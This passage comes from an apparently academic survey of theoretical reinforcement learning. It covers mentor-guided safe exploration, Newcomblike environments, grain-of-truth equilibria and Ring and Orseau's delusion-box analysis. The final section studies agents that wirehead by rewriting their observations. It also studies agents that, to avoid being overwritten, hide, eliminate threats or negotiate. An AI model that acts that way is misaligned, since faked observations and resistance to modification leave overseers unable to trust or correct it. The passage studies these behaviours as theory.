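The value gap barely reflects the danger of a fatal mistake before it happens. At step one million, the learner with the red lever is so unlikely to pull it soon that, with $\gamma=0.99$, its value is only about a millionth below the informed agent's. Once the lever has destroyed the learner, both values are 0, because the informed agent would start from the same destroyed state. The learner is therefore asymptotically optimal both before and after it pulls the lever.

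In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this way of scoring an agent "defining regret relative to prior errors". It doesn't count any past mistake against the agent, as in the example of the two doors, and they consider it unsuitable when some mistakes can't be repaired. A robotic vehicle, for example, can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

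Researchers already knew that learners designed for low regret in worlds without traps fall into traps where they exist. Cohen and his co-authors looked for a different benchmark because even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker demand than low regret, is too dangerous.

### Mentee

One proposed agent, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor could be a human or an existing program that we trust, and it need not be near optimal. At each step Mentee either hands control to the mentor or takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its own beliefs.

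Mentee begins with two priors, one over environments and one over policies that the mentor might be following. It updates the first on every percept and the second only on actions that the mentor chose. From these it calculates $J_m(s)$, the information it expected at step $s$ to gain by watching the mentor for $m$ steps. Counting steps from 0, it hands over control at step $t$ with probability

$$\beta_t=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,J_m(t-k)\Big\},$$

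where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily it asks. The rule is close to Inq's, and the terms with $k>0$ again make it likely enough that a session of several steps runs to its end. But Inq asks what it could learn from its own most informative plan, whereas Mentee asks what it could learn from the mentor's behaviour. It has no interest in the red lever if it is sure that the mentor won't touch it.

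For example, suppose Mentee knows that the mentor always pulls the same arm of a slot machine, and gives equal prior weight to the arm paying out 80% or 20% of the time. The expected information gain from one pull is 0.19 units. With $\eta=1$, the single-step term alone makes Mentee hand over control with a probability of nearly 10%. Once payouts exceed failures by four, that term contributes less than 0.2%.

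Cohen and his co-authors prove two results for agents with a bounded horizon, provided that both priors have finite entropy and include the truth. The probability of handing over control goes to zero with probability 1. And in the long run Mentee's value is at least the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\;\big(V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h)-V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h)\big)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

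The first result holds because there is only a finite amount to learn, which is also why Inq eventually stops exploring. The second holds because Mentee's predictions become correct for both its own policy and the mentor's. Mentee always chooses the policy that looks best under its beliefs, so it would switch if the mentor's policy were clearly better. Either result alone would be trivial, because an agent could match the mentor by always handing over control, or could never ask for help if it didn't have to perform as well as the mentor.

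In the second result, the mentor replaces the informed agent as the benchmark, but its value is still computed from the history that Mentee has produced. Mentee can therefore ruin itself and keep its guarantee. At its first step only the terms with $k=0$ exist, and their weights add up to about 0.64, so Mentee makes its first move alone with a probability of at least 35%, however little it knows. If its prior slightly favours the wrong one of two doors, it opens that door with at least this probability, and from then on the mentor could do no better than Mentee. Cohen and his co-authors acknowledge the general problem. They claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, and warn that it may still destroy itself through a bad generalisation when it acts on its own.

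Experiments tested an approximate version of Mentee on 10 by 10 grids. A dispenser at least five moves from the start gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell has a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gives a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random. All the learners used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It handed control to the mentor in 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

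Mentee unsurprisingly outperformed the other learners, which had no mentor to show them where the traps were and explored until they fell into one. The comparison with the mentor is more informative. The mentor wandered at random, so it was a poor guide to the reward, but Mentee learned from it which cells were safe and then collected the reward itself. Mentee still lost some reward because its requests for help declined slowly, and the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser it had already found.

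### Delegative reinforcement learning

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) also adds a helper, called the advisor, but keeps the informed agent as the benchmark and has it act from the first step, so the comparison counts all the reward a learner loses by entering a trap.

In this setting the learner has one extra action, delegation. If it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the learner sees both the choice and the result. The learner knows the reward of each state but not how actions lead from one state to another. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible environment and how the advisor would behave in it. One of these hypotheses must be true.

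The advisor must be what Kosoy calls "$\varepsilon$-sane". It never takes an action that lowers the best long-term value still attainable, and in every state it has a probability above $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long term. An advisor can meet both conditions and still perform quite poorly. For example, on a slot machine with four arms, no pull does lasting damage, so an advisor that pulls arms at random is $\varepsilon$-sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. A learner that always delegated to this advisor would never approach the informed agent's performance, so the learner has to improve on its advisor.

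The learner works in periods. At the start of each, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and tries to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them, because a sane advisor never takes a fatal action. If not, the learner delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, since otherwise a single far-fetched hypothesis could keep it delegating forever. This may discard the true hypothesis, but with ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001, the probability of that is at most about 0.9%.

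In the two-door example, a sane advisor always opens the good door, so the learner's two hypotheses are "world 1, and the advisor opens the right door" and "world 2, and the advisor opens the left door". Whichever hypothesis the learner draws, the advisor would never open the learner's preferred door if the other were true. The learner therefore delegates, the advisor opens the good door, and the regret is zero. Mentee couldn't infer which door is good from its mentor's choice alone, because it treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. If the mentor chooses the right door, Mentee learns nothing about what is behind the left one until it sees the result.

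Kosoy measures regret as the difference between the informed agent's value and the learner's, both computed at the first step. For $N$ hypotheses, $A$ actions and a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the bound is

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;C\,\Big(N^6\,\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon+A\big)(\tau+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

$C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\tau$ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward the learner can lose through a recoverable mistake. The bound goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, because each one is expected to reduce uncertainty by some minimum amount. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the learner looks 10,000 times further ahead, the regret bound falls to a tenth, and the learner needs about ten times as many delegations.

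However, the bound only becomes informative for extremely patient learners. Regret on this scale can't exceed 1, but with ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\tau=10$, the bound would stay above 1 until $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeded about 355 million, even if $C$ were 1. The learner also depends on $\gamma$, so the theorem describes a series of different learners, as Hutter's result does for agents with longer and longer fixed lifetimes.

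The assumption about the advisor is harder to accept than the slow rate. The algorithm treats every action the advisor might take as safe, so if the advisor made a fatal mistake once in a thousand times, the algorithm would treat the fatal action as safe too. Human surgeons and pilots are the advisors we would most like to use, and they do make such mistakes.

### Worlds where no situation recurs

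Kosoy's result assumes finitely many states, hypotheses and actions. Some assumptions are necessary even when an agent can ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also show that an algorithm can avoid both if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't catastrophic.

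Plaut and colleagues extend this to maximising reward in worlds with infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice. Their agent predicts what the mentor would do in the present state. If it has seen the mentor take that action in a similar state, it acts on the prediction, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The method relies on "local generalization", the assumption that what the mentor does in one state is almost as good in a similar one.

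The benchmark is the mentor, but unlike Mentee's mentor it starts where the agent started and follows its own path. If the mentor goes through the good door and the agent through the bad one, the agent's regret after $m$ steps is $m-1$. For states described by $n$ numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow like

$$m^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The averages per step therefore go to zero, but very slowly if $n$ is large. With $n=1$ they shrink like $m^{-1/4}$, and a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many steps. With $n=10$ it takes $10^{22}$ times as many.

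The agent also has to measure the distance between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Since the agent never observes its rewards, it cannot discover that it could do better than the mentor. By contrast, Kosoy's learner and Mentee can both surpass their helpers.

### Why not simply ask for Bayes-optimality?

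A Bayes-optimal learner doesn't have to try everything. In Orseau's search example, it permanently stopped searching after one failed attempt. Cohen and his co-authors call this behaviour reasonable, given what their theorem implies about the alternative.

In the online discussion of the theorem, a reader asked why they then recommended mentors and parents for artificial agents instead of Bayes-optimality. Cohen replied that the two are compatible, since the simplest version of the idea is a Bayes-optimal agent with a parent. Without a parent, this agent may explore too much or too little, depending entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior (the dogmatic prior is the extreme case). It balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent does, but nobody can say that the balance is right. A parent can steer the agent towards situations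 where learning and safety conflict less, as parents of small children do when they arrange the surroundings so that a child can break an arm but not its neck.

Cohen's reply is right that Bayes-optimality guarantees nothing about performance in any particular environment. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* calls the criterion too weak for this reason, and also too strong because no one can compute what it requires. But Cohen's reply makes Mentee and Bayes-optimality look more compatible than they are. Mentee asks for help based on how much it would learn, while a Bayes-optimal agent would ask only if it expected to gain reward by asking.

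These can conflict. The earlier learner with $\gamma=0.5$ has a safe arm that pays 0.6 and an untried arm that either always pays 1 (probability 0.3) or always pays nothing. The learner can also ask a mentor, which it knows always pulls the untried arm. Asking once is worth 0.51 and never asking is worth 0.6, so a Bayes-optimal learner never asks. If the untried arm is good, the mentor's value is 1 and the learner's stays at 0.6, the kind of shortfall that Mentee's guarantee rules out. With $\eta=1$, Mentee asks with probability at least 0.3 at every step until it has seen the arm's payout, although each time asking is a mistake by its own beliefs.

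That drawback is justified only if we trust the mentor's judgement more than the learner's prior. Delegative reinforcement learning relies on the same trust. According to *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the learner avoids all the traps the advisor knows about and converges to the Bayes-optimal policy under the advisor's beliefs, a policy the advisor could not have worked out alone. The learner is as vulnerable as the advisor to traps the advisor doesn't know about.

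## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

In the environments considered so far, the next percept depends on the history and on the action the agent takes, but not on how the agent came to choose that action. This assumption fails when others can predict the agent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know the day's style, so they treat the car the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving does better because it causes fewer accidents. But if a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut these cars off, and careful driving gives worse results than it did when the style was chosen at random.

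Bell and colleagues model such cases with what they call Newcomblike decision processes. These are finite Markov decision processes in which the rewards and transitions may also depend directly on the agent's policy $\pi$, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. With a single state, let $q_\pi(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ when the environment is responding to $\pi$. The policy then earns

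$$V(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,q_\pi(a)$$

per round on average. On an ordinary slot machine $q$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it is best always to take the action with the highest $q$. Here, a change of policy also changes what every action is worth.

A Newcomblike process responds to whatever policy the agent currently has. Lattimore and Hutter's environment that rewards disagreement instead contains a copy of one fixed program, and would keep using that copy if another agent took over.

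### Newcomb's problem

The name comes from a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by drawing an action from the agent's policy, independently of the agent's own draw. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the opaque box is full with probability $p$. The two choices are then worth

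$$q_\pi(\text{one})=1{,}000{,}000\,p,\qquad q_\pi(\text{both})=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000 .$$

Taking both boxes is worth \$1,000 more whatever $p$ is. But the policy as a whole earns

$$V(\pi)=1{,}000+999{,}000\,p,$$

which rises with $p$. The best policy is always to take one box, for \$1,000,000, while always taking both earns \$1,000.

The conflict arises because the predictor responds to the agent's policy, not its action. If it instead predicted the action with 99% accuracy, taking one box would be worth \$990,000 on average and taking both would be worth \$11,000. The problem would then be an ordinary two-armed bandit, and an ordinary learner would find the better arm.

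### Why learners settle only on ratifiable policies

A value-based learner estimates the value of each action and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if, when the environment responds to that policy, every action the policy ever takes is among the best available. In Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always taking both boxes is strongly ratifiable.

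They prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy, provided that it explores forever but ever more rarely, and that its estimates become correct if its policy settles. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the condition on estimates if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy and the learning rates are suitable. The proof supposes that the policy has settled near some $\pi$. The environment then almost always responds to $\pi$, so the estimates approach $q_\pi$. If some action were better under $\pi$ than one the learner still takes, the learner would shift towards it, so its policy would not have settled.

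A learner that settles on one choice in Newcomb's problem therefore settles on taking both boxes and earns \$1,000 per round. If it starts out taking both, for example, the predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty. The learner then gets nothing when it occasionally takes only that box, so it keeps taking both.

The theorem doesn't apply if the policy never settles. Suppose another learner starts out taking one box and keeps a plain average of the rewards from each choice. It occasionally tries taking both boxes and gets \$1,001,000 each time, because the predictor expects it to take one. Once the average for both boxes is higher, the learner switches, the predictor empties the opaque box, and a single payment of \$1,000 pulls that average back below the average for one box. The learner returns to one box and needs about a thousand more experiments to make up for the loss. It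 never stops switching, but it takes one box in nearly all rounds and its average reward approaches \$1,000,000.

A learner that stops experimenting can also settle on one box, because it no longer finds out what both boxes would bring. It must still satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it keeps taking are equally good under its policy. In some environments no optimal policy meets even this condition. In an example from Bell and colleagues, an agent takes the first of two actions with probability $p$, and the rewards are

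$$q_\pi(a_1)=1-100\,(p-\tfrac12)^2,\qquad q_\pi(a_2)=-100\,(p-\tfrac12)^2 .$$

Action $a_1$ always pays 1 more than the alternative, but the environment penalises predictable agents. The best policy takes $a_1$ with probability $p=0.505$ and earns about 0.50 per round. No value-based learner can converge to this policy, because it would learn that $a_1$ pays more. The only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take $a_1$, which earns −24 per round.

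At least one strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he expects to find the agent. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always gives nearly all its probability to the action that currently looks best can't converge to an even mixture, so its policy never converges.

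A softmax learner, which gradually shifts probability towards better-looking actions, can converge to a mixture. In experiments on a version where Aleppo is less deadly, it reliably learned the optimal policy of going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. However, Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges in that problem, because its updates tend to move it away from the even mixture when it gets close.

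### The best policy or the best action

In an ordinary environment, an agent that always takes the best action also has the best policy. In Newcomb's problem, the best action differs from the one the best policy chooses, so the informed agent can be defined in two ways. It can follow the best policy, with the predictor responding to that policy, or it can take the best action while the predictor still responds to the learner's policy.

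| Learner's policy | Learner earns | Shortfall from the best policy | Shortfall from the best action given its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 | \$1,000 |
| Coin toss | \$500,500 | \$499,500 | \$500 |
| Always both boxes | \$1,000 | \$999,000 | \$0 |

The value gap depends on whether the predictor notices when an informed agent takes over from the learner, so we can't use it to decide which comparison to make. The expectimax recursion doesn't help either, because it compares actions with the percept probabilities held fixed. Using it would mean giving up the policy of always taking one box for an extra \$1,000 that no fixed policy can keep collecting.

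The best policy is the better benchmark for scoring a learner, because an agent that follows it could earn \$1,000,000 in every round. Predicting where a value-based learner will settle requires the ratifiable policy, even though it earns only \$1,000. In ordinary environments, a single informed agent serves both purposes. The convergence theorem holds whether or not a rational agent's policy must be ratifiable, which philosophers dispute.

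A learner can avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results that such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider. In Newcomb's problem, a learner could follow each of the two deterministic policies for 100 rounds and would average \$1,000,000 from one-boxing and \$1,000 from two-boxing. But trying policies one by one is slow when there are many states, and a learner that tries only deterministic policies would miss the best policy in Death in Damascus, which is a mixture.

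### Other learners and the grain of truth

Other learners also respond to an agent's policy, although they may know it only from the agent's past actions. For any one agent, the game and the other players' policies together form an ordinary environment, in which percepts depend on the history and the agent's actions. Leike calls this the agent's subjective environment. If it belongs to the agent's environment class, the theorems about single learners apply.

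It is hard to find a class of environments that contains the true one, because the other players in it may be as powerful as the agent. AIXI, for example, is not computable, so a world containing a second AIXI is outside its class. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied players who each give positive prior probability to the policies the others actually follow, a condition they called a grain of truth.

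Leike illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The class contains, for every $t$, the policy that cooperates until step $t$ or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the policy that starts defecting only after the opponent has. The Bayes-optimal response to any prior over this class is also in the class, so two players who respond this way have a grain of truth. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, breaks this property because the best response to the enlarged class may lie outside it. Adding that response too changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best response, which may again lie outside the class.

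The solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers queries about whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above a given number, even if that program also uses the oracle. Such queries could lead to contradictions, for example if a program used the oracle to determine which output it was more likely to give and then gave the other one. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the given number, so this program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The class of environments that programs can compute with this oracle includes all computable environments and also environments containing Bayes-optimal agents for the class itself. The oracle is not computable, but a program can approximate it ever more closely without being able to determine how close the approximation is.

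### Thompson samplers approach a Nash equilibrium

A policy is an $\varepsilon$-best response if its value gap in the agent's subjective environment is below $\varepsilon$. If every player's policy is an $\varepsilon$-best response, the players are in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain $\varepsilon$ or more by changing policy alone. If all players are informed, each one's optimal policy depends on all the others'. Leike proves that a consistent set of such policies exists and forms an exact Nash equilibrium.

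For learners, he proves that if every player's policy belongs to the oracle class and is asymptotically optimal in mean over that class, the probability that any given player is making an $\varepsilon$-best response goes to 1. Thompson sampling meets both requirements. When every player uses it, each player's subjective environment is also in the class, so the theorem about a single Thompson-sampling learner applies to each player separately. The players don't need to know the game or one another's policies. The result covers only histories that arise, whereas informed players would also respond optimally after moves that nobody makes.

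Bayes-optimal players can fail in these environments. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. Suppose the first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the time, although always showing heads would win every time. Both players can go on like this forever if they have dogmatic priors, which make them believe they would lose all future reward by deviating. Players who know the rules of the game can't believe this. For known repeated games, Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayes-optimal players with a grain of truth converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

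*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) first presented the oracle class as a solution and describes the result as purely theoretical. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the 2016 paper neither fully stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and the newer paper supplies one. The newer paper also constructs a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy include the truth, a problem that Catt and his co-authors had left open for Self-AIXI.

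### Best responses with bad outcomes

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect are in an exact Nash equilibrium. Each has a value of 1/4, and an informed agent that replaced one of them could do no better, since cooperating with a defector earns nothing. Both value gaps are therefore 0, although each player would get 3/4 if both cooperated. The informed agent takes the other player's policy as given, so the gap doesn't include what the two could gain by changing their policies together.

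Exploration can also cause the bad outcome. Suppose the other player cooperates until the learner defects and then defects forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, cooperating is worth 0.75, while defecting is worth $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.25=0.325$. If the learner defects once to see whether the other player forgives, the best value it can still attain falls permanently to 0.25. Once the learner adapts by defecting, its value gap is 0 again.

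### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues study "embedded Bayesian agents", which treat their own actions as evidence about the other players. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy. The agent updates its beliefs on both its actions and its percepts, and chooses the action with the best expected results given that it takes that action. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory.

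Suppose two such agents with the same prior repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma=0$, so each considers only the current round. If both cooperate, each gets 2 units, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent assigns prior probability $\alpha$ to the other having the same policy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from a known distribution. If the policies are the same, cooperating gains 1 unit, because the other agent will cooperate too. If the other's policy is independent, cooperating loses 1 unit whatever the other does. The agent therefore cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to have the same policy.

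Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from the distribution defects for $k$ rounds against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, both agents defect at first. If $m_3=0.2$, this probability reaches 0.56 after three rounds. If it was still below one half after two rounds, both agents start cooperating in round 4. Each further round in which they act alike can only raise this probability, so they cooperate forever. If $\alpha=0.05$ and $m_k$ never falls below 0.1, the probability never exceeds 0.35, and they defect forever.

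The prior therefore determines which outcome the agents reach. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This preference for short descriptions is a reason to take the possibility of a copy seriously, but it doesn't show that an actual opponent is a copy.

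Their general result for repeated games concerns a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Embedded agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their priors include the truth about the universe, themselves included, and rule out no history. The agents must also know their own reward functions and see one another's actions. If each agent's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the others' policies, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's, and the agents approach ordinary Nash equilibria.

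In general environments, where an agent must also learn what rewards its actions bring, the corresponding guarantee is much weaker. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, forms a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of dogmatic beliefs. An agent that doesn't model itself can also learn to cooperate in this setting, by falsely believing that its own choice causes the other player to copy it. As long as both players always act alike, neither sees evidence against this belief.

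The cooperating twins never become optimal by the usual benchmark, an informed agent that takes the other twin's policy as fixed. That agent would defect against a cooperating twin and get 3 per round, 1 more than each twin gets by cooperating. Twins that always defect have no such shortfall, but they get only half as much as cooperating twins. As in Newcomb's problem, an agent whose counterpart reasons the same way cannot get the extra unit, because both would defect.

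Meulemans and colleagues therefore define another benchmark, the "embedded equilibrium", in which the value of a deviation is calculated using a commonly known probability distribution over how the players' policies depend on one another. If the twins always act alike under this distribution, a twin that considers defecting expects the other to defect too, so cooperation is optimal. In repeated games, embedded agents with identical beliefs come close to such an equilibrium. However, applying this benchmark requires knowing the true environment and the other players' policies, and also specifying what the others would have done if the agent had chosen differently. Observing two twins that always cooperate provides no evidence about what would have happened if one had defected.

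## Ring and Orseau's use of informed agents to predict self-deception

A robot that earns reward for keeping a room tidy can tidy the room, or it can hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera. In 2011, Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves in this way. The learners they considered are incomputable, so nobody can run one to see what it does. For several of their answers, they instead worked out what an informed agent would do and expected the learner to eventually do the same. They presented most of the results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" and gave proofs only where they could.

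### Four agents and their informed variants

All the agents run the expectimax recursion with a prior $\rho$ over environments, which here are deterministic programs. For a history $h$, $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with $h$, and it falls whenever an observation rules some of them out. The agents differ in their utility, which replaces reward, and in how they weight future steps.

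| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for the next $m$ steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for the next $m$ steps |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 for the step $m$ steps ahead, 0 for all others |

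With the universal prior, the reward-seeking agent is AIXI. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. If four environments each have a weight of 1/4 and an observation contradicts three of them, $\rho(h)$ falls from 1 to 1/4, and the agent's utility rises from −1 to −1/4.

To plan, each agent values an action by averaging over the observations that might follow:

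$$v(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(hao).$$

The informed variant replaces $\rho$ with $\mu$ only in this line, so the informed prediction-seeking agent plans with the true environment but still predicts from the prior. It may know that a lamp is about to turn red and that it will predict green.

This restriction is necessary because the environment is deterministic. If the agent also predicted from $\mu$, it would be right at every step whatever it did. All policies would then be equally good, and the informed variant could not be used to forecast behavior. The knowledge-seeking agent would have the same problem, since every history $h$ it produces is consistent with the true environment, so $\mu(h)$ is always 1.

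### The delusion box

The delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a box that stands between it and the agent. Each action has two parts, a program $d_t$ for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. If the inner environment sends out $o^e_t$, the agent observes

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

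At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment cannot read the program.

For a reward-seeking agent, this closely resembles a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. The term "wireheading" comes from that experiment. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the analogy precise for such agents but points out that it can't be as precise for agents without a reward signal. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, classify the ways an agent can wirehead when no clear boundary separates it from its environment.

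A reward-seeking agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. A learner doesn't know at first that the box exists, so let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than $P$, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The learner therefore uses the box at the latest when

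$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields 0.5, the threshold is $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. If it yields 0.9, the threshold is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. An agent that already does well has less to gain, so it must be surer that the box exists.

These figures are upper limits, and a learner that can try the box for one step and then go back to work needs much less confidence. By the same calculation as for the untried arm of the slot machine, with $\gamma=0.99$, a single trial is worthwhile once $P$ exceeds about 0.01 when work gives a reward of 0.5, or about 0.08 when it gives 0.9.

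The goal-seeking agent uses the box because its goal is defined by what it observes. Suppose a string of 3 observations would satisfy the goal, but producing it honestly takes 10 steps. Utility halves with each step, so forging the string is worth at least $P\cdot2^{-3}$ and the honest route is worth $2^{-10}$. The agent forges the string if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. If the honest route also took 3 steps, the threshold would be 1 and the argument would not show that the agent uses the box.

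The prediction-seeking agent does best when its observations are easy to predict. A predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it learns an environment $q$ with weight $\rho(q)$. Suppose the true program has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, while all environments with a delusion box have a total weight of $2^{-20}$. The learner then makes about 20 errors before it is convinced that there is a box, but would make about 1,000 before it learned the inner environment. It can stop making errors after the first 20 by programming the box to show a constant picture.

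For the knowledge-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau argue from the informed variant. This agent can't learn which of the environments with a box it is in from observations it has written itself. In the same example, those observations can't lower $\rho(h)$ below $2^{-20}$, whereas observations from the inner environment could lower it toward $2^{-1000}$. The informed knowledge-seeker therefore does not use the box consistently. They expect the learner to behave similarly, and conclude that it is the only one of the four learners that avoids constant self-deception.

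### Agents that the environment can overwrite

An agent in the real world must also consider damage to itself. In the second half of the paper, the agent's code is stored in the inner environment, which can read and change it, while an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent takes into account what that code will do when it plans.

Ring and Orseau compare the four agents with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the informed reward-seeking agent is equivalent to the informed survival agent in the special case where the code is always either the original or a "simpleton" that takes the same action forever and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The box lets the agent change its reward without losing any other information about the world.

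Under these conditions, an optimal reward-seeker with its original code always sets its reward to 1, and the simpleton always gets 0. The reward at each step therefore depends only on whether the code is intact, just like the survival agent's utility. Both agents plan equally far ahead, so the same outcomes in the inner environment are best for both.

For example, suppose a job gives a reward of 0.9 per step but carries a 1% risk per step that something overwrites the agent. Hiding gives no reward and carries a 0.1% risk per step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no box, working is worth 0.45 and hiding is worth 0, so a reward-seeking agent works. With a box, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step whether it works or hides, until something overwrites the agent. Working is then worth 0.50 and hiding 0.91, so it hides. A survival agent would also calculate 0.50 for working and 0.91 for hiding.

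The agents are equivalent in what they do in the inner environment, but they may use the box differently. A survival agent gains nothing by setting its reward to 1. Ring and Orseau also think this agent would usually keep the box from interfering with its observations, because it needs accurate information about threats.

The prediction-seeking agent also resembles a survival agent if the alternative code would expose it to the unpredictable outside world. But it has to replace its observations completely, so it can't watch for danger while it uses the box. The paper calls this a "cruel dilemma". The informed agent's behavior is a poor predictor of the learner's here, because in a deterministic world the informed agent can calculate every future threat without looking, so blinding itself does it no harm. The learner can't do this and may die if it blinds itself.

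Depending on its goal, the goal-seeking agent may pursue the goal honestly, or it may first make itself safe and then forge its observations. The paper lists hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to become safe.

A knowledge-seeking agent also needs intact code, because a simpleton doesn't choose informative actions. Even with intact code, the agent must still find something new, so Ring and Orseau argue that its informed version can't be reduced to a survival agent.

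| Statement | Claim | Argued for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reward-seeking agent uses the box | The learner |
| 2 | The goal-seeking agent uses the box | The learner |
| 3 | The prediction-seeking agent uses the box | The learner |
| 4 | The knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently | The informed agent, then extended to the learner |
| 5 | The survival agent stops exploring in some environments | The learner |
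| 6 | The reward-seeking agent is equivalent to the survival agent | The informed agent, then extended to the learner |
| 7 | The knowledge-seeking agent is not reducible to a survival agent | The informed agent only |

The paper recommends the knowledge-seeking agent as perhaps the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This recommendation depends on statements 4 and 7, whose arguments concern the informed agent. It therefore holds for a learning agent only if that agent comes to behave like its informed variant.

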